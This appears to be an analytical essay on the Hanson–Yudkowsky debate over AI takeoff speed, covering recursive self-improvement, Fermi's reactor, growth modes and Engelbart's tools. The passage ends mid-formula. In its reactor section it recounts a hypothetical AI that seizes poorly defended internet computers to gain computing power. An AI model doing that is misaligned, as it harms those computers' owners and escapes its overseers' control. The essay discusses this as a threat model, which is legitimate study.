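Yudkowsky took the change from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y) as the general pattern for recursion. Progress used to depend on elapsed time, and now its rate depends on the progress already made. The step is a rule of thumb, not a derivation. In the bond example, m even changes from dollars per year in the first equation to an interest rate in the second.

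The example also does not establish the fourth premise. Reinvesting the interest produces steady exponential growth, which is neither stagnation nor an explosion. Yudkowsky needed a further argument to rule out an intermediate outcome like this for AI.

He argued that an AI would feed the result of a whole chain of processes, from its algorithms through its knowledge to its solutions, back into itself. Progress would die out if each improvement led to too little further improvement, and accelerate if it led to more than enough. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole. He thought the evolution of human brains made such returns even less likely, though whether the mathematics leaves so little room for steady growth is a separate question.

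One of Yudkowsky's real examples of a program that stagnates is an optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into machine code that runs faster. If it processes its own code, it becomes faster too, but it still translates programs in the same way, so a second pass usually gains nothing. Yudkowsky considered an exception, a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every improvement. If the first pass makes it 20% faster and each further gain is one-fifth of the one before, the total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never exceeds 25%.

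EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, went further. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could revise these rules, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its changes to itself soon stopped leading to more changes, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people search efficiently. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation of the failure quite plausible.

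Both programs removed some of the protection and still stagnated, so the third premise alone does not imply a takeoff. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do most of the work until an AI was good enough for one improvement to lead to several others.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

Progress can also jump without any self-rewriting. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described three ways in which steady effort can lead to sudden change.

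Yudkowsky used farming as an example of a cascade, in which one innovation leads to another. Farming kept people in one place, which led to repeated trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. No one who judged farming only by how much food it produced would have predicted writing. Yudkowsky suspected that the specialization farming allowed did more for human thought than the larger population did.

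In a cycle, the same process repeats, and the output of each round becomes the input of the next, as when interest is reinvested. Cycles are more regular than cascades and easier to measure, which is why economists can study them. Yudkowsky admitted that something so regular seems an odd source of sudden change, but used a nuclear reactor to show how it can be one.

An insight such as Newton's calculus can lead to other insights, but repeating Newton's reasoning would not produce a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky thought that researchers who gained an insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without it. He also thought that an AI's progress would jump once it could do AI theory itself.

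The next day he added recursion to the list, along with what he called magic, meaning advances that people cannot imagine beforehand. Victorians asked about the future would have mentioned flying machines and gigantic engines, but not nanotechnology. He argued that if about a century of human thought could produce such surprises, a mind smarter than ours would probably find faster ways to improve itself than we can think of. This is a fair warning against treating the known routes as a complete list, but it does little to support any particular forecast, because unforeseen obstacles are also possible.

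### Fermi's reactor

In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of graphite and uranium in layers at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

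On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team began pulling out the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons and kept the multiplication factor, k, down. After each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. With k at only 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or growth of about 16,000 times.

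Yudkowsky compared this with a factor of 0.9994. At that value, each neutron added to the pile leads on average to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k), or about 1,667 neutrons,

counting the first. With a steady supply of new neutrons, the count levels off. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit, and the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,156 generations. Raising k by about one part in 800 makes the difference between levelling off and growing until something stops the reaction. An observer who relied on the trend would have expected the last step to end like the earlier ones.

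The reactor therefore shows that a process can behave completely differently when its parts have barely changed. Yudkowsky used this in "Hard Takeoff", posted on 2 December, to suggest how an AI might suddenly cross a threshold. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a legal way to pay for more computing power. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made its search only ten times faster, it could finish the fifty years' work in five. Every later improvement would also have more hardware to run on. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which raises k without changing how atoms split.

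But the reactor does not show that any AI has a multiplication factor above 1, or how fast an AI above that threshold would improve, which also depends on how long each round takes. The neutron count in Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes, over 1,156 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If it had lasted a thousandth of a second, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the count in just over a second. Ord (2026) makes the equivalent point about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that its capabilities cannot grow towards infinity within a finite time unless the time needed for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round required months of training, an AI could be well above the threshold and still take years to improve much.

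Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, whereas uranium atoms were as easy to split at the end of Fermi's 28 minutes as at the beginning. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this in a counterpart of k for AI research:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a measures how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives the development process, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. R can fall back below 1 when σ rises, so an explosion in this sense may be brief.

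Burtsev finds that if an improvement takes time τ to lead to better research, its effects can grow at a rate of at most ln R/τ, however much research goes on at once. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effects would take at least ten months to double. Many laboratories that learn from one another can also sustain growth that none of them could sustain alone, so even an R above 1 would not imply a local takeoff.

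Yudkowsky himself pointed out another difference. An AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code again and again, as one neutron after another can split uranium. It has to find something new each time, so its progress would be less smooth and predictable than the pile's. He suggested that an observer taking a broad enough view might still ask how many further improvements each improvement led to on average.

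One reader complained that Hanson had no reason to dispute the reactor story, since Fermi had made a confident prediction from a well-established theory and Hanson was the one claiming to do that in this debate. Another reader answered that Fermi had a precise mechanism he could test, while Hanson was fitting a rough trend to several historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. In 2008 nobody could calculate an AI's multiplication factor as Fermi had calculated k, so the comparison could show what a threshold would mean without locating it.

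### The objection that this feedback is old

Several readers denied that minds improving minds was new. They pointed again to sexual selection and culture, and added that engineers use computers to design better computers. On this view, humanity has been in an intelligence explosion for a long time.

Yudkowsky replied that none of this rewrites the brain's algorithms. He wanted a separate term for an AI that rewrites its own source code, if only so people could argue about whether the two kinds of feedback would have similar effects.

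A reader suggested a harder case, in which people reach the cognitive level by altering the genes that build the human brain. Yudkowsky expected slow returns from this, because nobody understands well how genes affect the brain and each generation takes about eighteen years to grow up. He thought that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society but would not be an intelligence explosion. Evidently, changing the brain's algorithms leads to an intelligence explosion only if the changes come quickly and whoever makes them understands what they are changing.

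Hanson's best example of old feedback came from computing. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, proposed a set of computer tools that would help people make better tools. His team built many of them but never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the tools helped with the visible parts of thinking but not the hidden parts. Suppose Engelbart thought that struggling with a typewriter took up ten times more of a writer's mental effort than it did. A word processor that he expected to make the writer 20% more productive would then add only 2%, because it doesn't help the brain come up with good sentences.

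Yudkowsky had used a figure of 10% for the benefits of computing, and Hanson asked whether he really thought modern computers had made office workers only that much more productive. Hanson added that many innovations had increased the range of things people could change, and he saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to the mind's architecture. Yudkowsky replied that office work was the wrong measure, because only gains that go into making still better tools can build on themselves.

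On 5 December, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", he proposed measuring such feedback by adding something to what a process has accumulated and seeing whether its growth speeds up. He imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, bringing the friend's income to $100,500. If the friend then received an unexpected $10,000, the friend would spend it and earn no more than before. Someone who always invests half of any windfall would instead have a higher income from then on.

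Yudkowsky applied the test to Intel, whose chips were then doubling in power about every eighteen months. He guessed that the doubling time would lengthen to nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and shorten to seventeen if they received sealed computers from 2018. He then imagined that the engineers and the rest of the economy were software running on the chips the engineers designed. In that case, chips six doublings ahead would make everything run 64 times as fast, including the design of the next chips. He did not offer this as a realistic forecast, and it involves only faster minds, not smarter ones. He also admitted that he had never worked at Intel and might be wrong about its engineers.

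The test is useful because it depends on how strong the feedback is rather than whether it is new. By this standard, AI research in 2026 looks quite unlike chip design in Yudkowsky's example. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its latest model compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Researchers who finish four times as many experiments may also learn less from each, so progress may have increased less than output.

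Hanson also objected to the definition of "recursive". If it meant accelerating growth, it was an open question whether any given process was recursive. If it meant a loop in which factors encourage one another, many such loops had existed without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky said he instead meant a situation in which one might replace y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). Hanson answered that a process either fits this description or does not, so Yudkowsky could hardly call Engelbart's tools "not recursive enough".

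Hanson was right about the wording, but the underlying idea allows degrees. Someone who reinvests 0.1% of their earnings has a feedback loop, though a very weak one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that a broad definition of the term, in which a technology contributes to its own improvement, could fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They ask instead whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stopped growing. By their rough estimate, the feedback was not yet strong enough for that in September 2026, but it was getting stronger.

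The objectors are right that feedback is old, and Yudkowsky is right that we learn little from its existence until we know its strength. In a discussion of future research, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) says that recursive modification does not necessarily lead to sustained acceleration, even when the first few generations of an AI do get better at improving themselves.

### An argument by analogy

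Hanson thought much of the dispute was about which abstractions to use. People can describe almost any new thing as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar. Growth had opened new channels for growth before, and Hanson wanted to know how similar those cases were to an AI improving its own architecture. Yudkowsky answered that the earlier cases lacked the important feedback loop. He compared extrapolating from them to extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere. The comparison assumes that the new loop matters as much to progress as air does to a bird, which was the point in dispute.

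He had been more modest in June, when he called his account "still mere analogic reasoning". He wrote that a real AI doing research on itself would not be Earth's history with its output fed back in, and that such analogies were at best good for qualitative predictions. Even for those, he was relying on many beliefs he had not yet published to decide which analogies to use. He also did not think that solving the equations in the bond example could describe a real self-improving AI.

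Yudkowsky still put the chance of a takeoff within a century above 70%, and in "Recursive Self-Improvement" he expected it to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. If the analogies support only as much as he says they do, these estimates must have come largely from his other beliefs about AI.

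## Hanson's history of economic growth and how growth compounds

Hanson's history tracks population and resource use, which show what he called "realized capability". It contains no theory of how minds work, and he stayed largely agnostic about which inventions had caused each change. Historians still dispute why farming and industry began, but a forecaster who only wants to know how much faster growth became, and how suddenly, can use the record without settling that dispute.

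### Two million years of output

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised in 2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, reasoning that extra production once went mostly into feeding extra people and income per head stayed near subsistence. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its oldest figures with newer ones that drew on genetics. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has published research on long-run growth, he was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period.

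In Hanson's account, a growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. The evidence for the first human mode, foraging, is thin. About 10,000 early humans lived two million years ago, and about 4 million people were alive when farming began. The population therefore grew by a factor of 400, or 8.6 doublings, an average of one every 230,000 years. Hanson had only one estimate in between, of about half a million people, which he dated to 750,000 BC. It fits steady growth well, but a single point cannot rule out long pauses and sudden bursts.

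Hanson tried two ways of joining the modes. The simpler was to add them up. Each mode grows at its own rate, and a faster one that starts out tiny eventually outgrows the rest. This sum needed four terms to fit the data, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that Hanson found hard to interpret. The alternative was a standard formula in economics, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which combines the old mode's output x with the new mode's output y:

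C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The larger a is, the closer C comes to the larger of x and y, and the more sharply the new mode takes over. If a is close to 0, the two modes complement each other and the change is slow. Hanson's best fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He thought the low value made sense because better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farms.

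The table compares both fits with the rounded figures that Hanson gave eight years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Doubling time | Sum of exponentials (2000) | CES version (2000) | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Unexplained intermediate term | 58 years | none | none |
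| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next mode | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The figures agree closely on foraging and farming but not on industry. In the CES version, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, and the 15-year doubling time that economists observe is a stage in a long, unfinished transition. An economy that doubled every 6.3 years would grow by 11.6% a year, a rate the world economy has never sustained. Hanson preferred this version in 2000, though it fit the data only slightly better, with an average error of 1.7% against 1.8% for the simple sum.

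Hanson also fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast the twentieth century. World output actually grew by a factor of 37. The sum of exponentials forecast a factor of 35, and the CES version only 22, mainly because it put the full transition to industry forty years later than it did when fitted to the complete data. The first result is impressive, but industry was already well under way in 1900, so the test does not show that either model could have forecast a new mode before it began. *A note on historical economic growth* also suggests that the record might be one continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate modes.

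### Projecting the next doubling time

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up by about as much as it had in past transitions. On his 2008 figures, farming had sped growth up by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of 900/15, or 60. Dividing the industrial doubling time by these factors gives

15 years / 60 = 0.25 years, or about three months;

15 years / 250 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks.

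Hanson, however, wrote that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give doubling times about three times as long. The 6.3-year doubling time would give nine days to five and a half weeks, which is closer to the published range. This matters because an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, far less than one that doubles every month.

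The 2000 paper used a third ratio, from before there were humans. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, and foragers' output doubled about 150 times as fast. Hanson divided 6.3 years by each of the three speedups and got 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this a remarkably precise estimate. But three ratios can agree by chance, and he conceded that brain size is not directly comparable with output. The simple sum, fitted to the same data, allowed anything from 18 days to 4 years.

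Hanson's forecast also changed as he revised the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he expected one "measured in days, not years", though he said the evidence for this was weak. All these forecasts imply that growth will become at least several times faster, but they differ too much for anyone to rely on a particular figure.

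Hanson thought the date of the next transition was harder to forecast than the growth rate that would follow it. By his count in 2008, output had doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so the next transition seemed overdue. If industry instead lasted sixteen doublings, as the growth of animal brains had, he expected the transition by around 2075. A transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution would take about three years to go from the first unusual growth to doubling every year. Over the next two years, the economy might grow a million-fold.

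In November 2008, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the growth pattern failed. Hanson gave a chance of between one-quarter and one-half that it would not continue roughly as before.

### How growth compounds

These curves describe growth but don't explain it. Hanson attributed growth to the way improvements in one part of an economy help the others. Better steel allows better machine tools, which make better pumps, which help mines produce more ore for steel.

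Scale also helps growth compound. A city, unlike a village, has enough work for a full-time lens grinder, who will notice improvements that an occasional grinder would miss. Hanson also held that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, and relatively few from research laboratories. A product therefore tends to improve faster when more people use it, and people in a larger economy can explore more innovations at once. But innovators use up the easiest ideas first. Growth speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

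A single invention usually makes little difference to the economy as a whole. A tractor has thousands of parts, and perfecting one of them doesn't improve the others. Hanson (1998) noted in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for is transporting the power. Computers were rapidly getting cheaper, but the bottleneck became the years it took to train people who understood both computers and the work they were supposed to help with.

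Because the many parts of the economy improve at different times, their gains average out. Hanson pointed to estimates of world output from 1950 to 2003, when growth was fairly steady despite enormous technical change, and no single technology had much visible effect on it. The averaging fails when many parts speed up together, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, so smooth growth within one mode does not rule out the start of another.

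Hanson used a small model of investment to show how broadly useful a technology would have to be to speed up the whole economy. Let s be the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, i the fraction of an investment's return that the investor gets to keep, p the rate at which people discount the future, and n the growth rate of the population. With Hanson's standard assumption about people's aversion to risk, they will invest a share s only if even the worst project they fund has a total yearly return of

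A = (p − n)/(i − s).

Consumption per person then grows at the rate sA − n. For 1995, Hanson used a discount rate of 3%, population growth of 1.4%, an investor's fraction of 50% (a somewhat arbitrary guess) and a share s of 34%. These values give a required return of 10% and growth in consumption per person of 2% a year. If s were 45%, the required return would be 32% and growth would be 13%. If s were 49%, the required return would be 160% and growth would be 77%.

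In this model, growth can be very fast only if the worst project that anyone funds pays extremely well. A technology would therefore have to improve almost every kind of investment, not just make a few industries hugely profitable. Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this, but thought that all new technologies together might do it in about a century and a half. In the mailing-list message, sent four days after the essay's date, he wrote that a faster growth mode might arrive within about fifty years. The message extrapolated from earlier modes, whereas the essay relied on the investment model.

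Hanson suggested that faster modes had not begun sooner because each becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A new mode may start as a small, fast-growing sector. Most such sectors slow down when the size of the whole economy limits them, but very rarely one changes the economy so much that total growth rises to match its own. Scientific journals are a possible example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Hanson took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode depends on networks of specialists who share what they learn.

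### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the November exchange with UberTool, an imaginary company that would try to keep this kind of feedback to itself. It might sell some minor patents, but only its own toolmakers would use the main advances. Hanson accepted that tools that help improve one another sometimes get better unusually fast. But he thought such bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

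When Hanson asked what could justify investing in such a plan, Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation in the same class as animal brains or human brains. He thought an innovation in the same class as farming would not be enough. He also said he would distrust a company that had such a plan and still talked about return on investment.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Engelbart's project. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, among other things, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and a skilled team worked on his plan for years. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group outpace everyone else, this group should have had a decent chance. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the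 early 1970s and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson thought Engelbart lacked more than a few key ideas. He doubted that even travelling through time to see modern software would have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He allowed that a few insights apply to a very wide range of problems, but thought most are narrow.

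Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as UberTool, and part of his explanation was close to Hanson's. Suppose a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If it becomes 50% more productive, its total progress rises by only 0.5%. But Yudkowsky thought this limit would hold only while the group depended on outside engineers. If an AI could do all of those engineers' work, the same 50% gain would apply to all the progress the group uses. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that assist people but much weaker evidence about a machine that can replace them.

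Hanson expected groups to keep depending on one another. In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that he quoted during the debate, he argued that futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories and research groups because humans evolved in small tribes that made most of what they needed. Isolated groups were becoming more capable, he wrote, but groups that traded were too, and they remained far ahead.

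In 2010 Hanson made a similar argument about minds by imagining a "city-ularity". By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson attributed most of that value to the way the city is organized, which nobody fully understands. Someone who discovered a deep theory of cities might design a much better city, sell the land for trillions and use the money to develop the theory further. Hanson thought nobody worries about this because a city works well only when its builders get many details right, and he believed the same was true of minds. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a programmer can copy software a thousand times and try a different change in each copy, which a planner cannot do with New York. Even if minds depend on details, an AI might accumulate them much faster than a city does.

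### The objection to the optimization story

Hanson bases his objection to Yudkowsky's history on this view of growth. He understood Yudkowsky to explain growth rates mainly by which optimizer is dominant, then by changes to the optimizer's structure, and last by ordinary inventions that make other inventions possible. He complained that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this order. If growth comes mostly from countless ordinary improvements, and from the larger markets and denser networks they support, then a history of a few structural changes leaves out most of what causes growth.

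The objection also applies to the forecast. Hanson argued that an AI able to change every part of its own design might not know which changes to make. If that knowledge has to accumulate slowly, as knowledge about farming or computers did, gaining the ability to rewrite itself might not be a dramatic event.

Yudkowsky's account allows for ordinary inventions with huge effects, but he never estimated how much of past growth came from them. Growth economists, by contrast, pay close attention to which changes raise growth rates.

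Hanson denied that his concepts were superficial. He argued that no features of a hammer are deeper than others, since weight and volume matter to someone who wants to carry it, while colour and texture matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration. He saw Yudkowsky's AI as a system whose capacity depended mainly on its knowledge and whose growth suddenly sped up, and he said economists had studied such systems for decades. Yudkowsky replied that people know which features of a hammer matter because they already understand what causes what. He thought grouping farming and industry with a self-improving AI assumed much of what Hanson needed to prove.

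### Where discoveries come from

Yudkowsky also doubted that economists had much to say about discovery. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he described economics as largely the study of production cycles. For example, someone turns a potato and an hour of labour into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes and starts again. Each discovery, by contrast, happens only once, and discoveries have no common unit for comparison. He concluded that economists mostly treat better technology as something scientists and engineers supply from outside the model, and leave cognitive scientists to explain how they do so. He invited readers to correct him.

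Hanson and others pointed Yudkowsky to endogenous growth theory. In older growth models, technology improves at a rate the economist assumes. In endogenous models, the rate depends on other things in the model, such as how many people do research, how much firms invest and how much existing knowledge researchers can build on. Hanson particularly recommended Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper "Recombinant Growth", in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Combinations soon become so plentiful that growth is limited by the effort needed to turn them into something useful. Yudkowsky wrote that his challenge had been answered and retracted the remark.

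His retraction settles whether economists study discovery, but not whether their models are detailed enough to forecast the effects of AI. One reader objected that endogenous growth theory had not given any country a reliable recipe for growth, and that it did not describe how thought works, so it could not be used to calculate what faster-learning minds would do. Hanson claimed only that the theory was at least as well thought out and as constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's, and the reader agreed. Hanson's own investment model, a simple endogenous one, has the gap that Yudkowsky complained of. It represents all the technical change that creates growth with a single function, and does not explain how people think of the projects this function describes.

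### A speedup without self-rewriting

In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced a revision of his growth paper and said that he basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. By 2008 he had a candidate for the technology that could cause it: machines that could replace human labour. He argued that energy, transport, construction and the other familiar sectors are each only a small part of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would do little more than make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and that equipment accounted for less than 10% of US output. Wages made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect almost everything.

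Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. For centuries the water had covered one task at a time, which mostly made the remaining human tasks more valuable. But if many jobs lie at about the same height, a small further rise will flood a huge number of them at once. He expected this to happen when machines, most likely brain emulations, came close to human ability at most tasks.

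In the IEEE Spectrum article, he gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and educate children, which could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of workers would then fall with it. Finally, a faster-growing economy would use more computers and put more resources into improving them. None of this requires machines to become smarter than people or to rewrite themselves.

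However, this mechanism does not clearly lead to doubling times of weeks. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *Testing My Growth Model* quoted results from a formal model in one of Hanson's papers. Without machine intelligence, world output in the model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With it, output grows by 45% a year and doubles about every 18 months. That is a tenfold speedup, well short of the 60-fold to 250-fold jumps in his historical record. Hanson chose conservative assumptions for this model, and other assumptions might give faster growth, but his forecast of a doubling time of a week to a month came from extrapolating the past.

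Later work also suggests that AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour. People can then invest some of the machines' output in more machines, and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

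## Did changes in the optimizer cause the great speedups?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that progress had sped up a few times in the past but disagreed about why. If changes to the optimizer drive progress, the largest speedups should have come when the optimizer changed most. Hanson used this prediction as a test in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, his reply of 23 June 2008.

### Hanson's test

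Hanson took Yudkowsky to rank the arrival of a new optimizer first, improvements to an existing optimizer second, and ordinary inventions last. He reasoned that, if this ranking was right, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, much less with cells, sex, writing and science, and less still with anything else.

He compared these predictions with five dramatic events in the fossil record and with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

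| Event | Approximate date | Place or cause in the theory, as Hanson read it | Hanson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 billion years ago | Improvement to the optimizer | Fits |
| Bacteria that grow in threads | 3.5 billion years ago | Ordinary innovation | Does not fit |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 billion years ago | Ordinary innovation | Does not fit |
| Sex | 1.1 billion years ago | Improvement to the optimizer | Fits |
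| Multicellular animals | 0.6 billion years ago | Ordinary innovation | Does not fit |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | New optimizer, through culture | Speedup no larger than the next two; cause left open |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | Writing | Wrong cause |
| Industry | 250 years ago | Scientific thinking | Wrong cause |

Hanson wrote that "perhaps two" of the five fossil events were improvements to the optimizer. He didn't say which, but his examples of such improvements include cells and sex. None of the five was the arrival of a new optimizer. By the ranking, human culture should have caused one of the two greatest speedups, but it was far less noticeable. He concluded that the fossils did not strongly support the ranking, though he thought the record was too poor to expect a close match.

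Readers objected to Hanson's choice of events. One said he had left out the beginning of life, which the reader thought belonged at the top of the ranking. Hanson answered that the first clear fossils are of cells. Another thought humans were very noticeable, since North America's large mammals disappeared at roughly the time people arrived. The date for sex is also doubtful, and Hanson put a question mark beside the event. Biologists now generally think the last common ancestor of all living cells with a nucleus already reproduced sexually. If so, sex is considerably older than 1.1 billion years, and two of the five events may be nearly a single event.

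Hanson thought the later record was a clearer test. He said that humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas the ranking implied a much larger jump for humans. The factors in his growth history are about 150, 250 and 60, but the first depends on his loose comparison with animal brain size, so it can't show whether the jump for humans was larger or smaller than the others.

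Hanson doubted that writing had caused the shift to farming. The two appeared at roughly the same time, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. He found it more plausible that people had slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. He also doubted that a scientific way of thinking had started the Industrial Revolution, because people in many times and places had thought that way without much practical result. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

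One reader objected that Yudkowsky had never said that writing led to farming. Hanson pointed to Yudkowsky's statements that everything goes faster after a meta-level change and that writing and science had shaped history. By all accounts everything went faster during the farming era, and writing was the closest in date of the changes Yudkowsky had named. The inference was reasonable, but Yudkowsky had not made it.

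### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky first answered in a comment on Hanson's post. He admitted that "the thought of 'farming' didn't cross my mind" when he was listing major innovations, and said this showed how different the two viewpoints were. The omission is awkward for someone explaining why human history sped up, since farming brought one of the largest speedups on record.

He then worked out how farming might fit. People learned that seeds grow into plants and told their children, which did not change the optimizer. Farming then replaced well-fed hunters with a hundred times as many badly fed farmers. Each farmer may have thought slightly worse than a hunter, but there were many more of them. Later, tax collectors took the surplus crops, and governments, cities and specialized professions followed. People in the cities then invented writing.

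Yudkowsky's November post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* instead traced writing to the debts farmers recorded when they traded. He offered both versions as interpretations and tested neither.

Hanson replied by asking why anyone should expect a future change to the optimizer to cause a speedup if past speedups had no particular connection with such changes.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 21 November. He said it had not occurred to him to derive predictions of this kind, and praised Hanson for trying. But he was interested in how fast a search finds new information, and he thought population and production were poor measures of that. A better weapon, for example, is a real discovery but may reduce the population. A factory owner may find a way to cut costs by 30% but earn no more, because competitors do the same and customers get all the benefit.

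Biologists have had similar trouble measuring progress. Yudkowsky cited George Williams, whose 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* criticized the common measures. One measure was the complexity of an animal's body, but an animal may have several bodies in one lifetime. The liver fluke, a parasitic worm, swims to a snail, multiplies inside it in two further forms, burrows out, swims to a blade of grass and matures inside a sheep. It might seem more advanced than a mammal if judged by a simple count of its forms. Williams also noted that fishery biologists feared lampreys and other archaic fish because these fish competed so well with modern ones.

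Even a real change in the speed of evolution might be hard to see in fossils. Yudkowsky recalled a dispute about the Cambrian explosion, when the main groups of animals appeared. One side asked why evolution had been so much slower since, and the other answered that the groups had differed little at the time and seem important only because of what their descendants became. Yudkowsky was also unsure whether sex should lead to more species or fewer, because it speeds up adaptation but also keeps a population mixing its genes.

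He added another reason in *Life's Story Continues*. Changes to the optimizer are so rare, he argued, that most of the record must reflect ordinary innovations that lead to other innovations, so a great speedup without such a change did not trouble him.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could then agree that meta-level innovations may be larger on average, but that many other factors matter too, such as how many new possibilities an innovation opens up. Hanson conceded little by this, since he had already written in June that meta-level innovations were probably stronger, other things being equal. Yudkowsky, however, no longer had a theory that predicted which past events would be the largest.

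### A model of evolution with and without sex

Sex provides a better test than the fossil record, because biologists can compare sexual populations with asexual ones. The physicist David MacKay made this comparison in 1999 with a simple model. Each genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies before reproducing.

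Without sex, children differ from their parents only through mutation. More mutation gives selection more variety, but it also spoils more good bits. At the best mutation rate, the population gains up to roughly one good bit per generation, however long the genome is.

In sexual reproduction, each child gets about half its bits from each parent. This shuffling produces variety without spoiling any good bits. Children are on average as fit as their parents, but some are much fitter, and the gain in fitness per generation grows with the square root of G, the number of bits in the genome.

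Suppose a genome has 10,000 bits and every bit starts out random. The average individual has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2, or 50. The upper half of a bell curve has an average about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so the survivors have 5,040 good bits on average, and so do their children. Selection also reduces the variety a little. After a few generations the gain settles at about

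0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f)) bits per generation,

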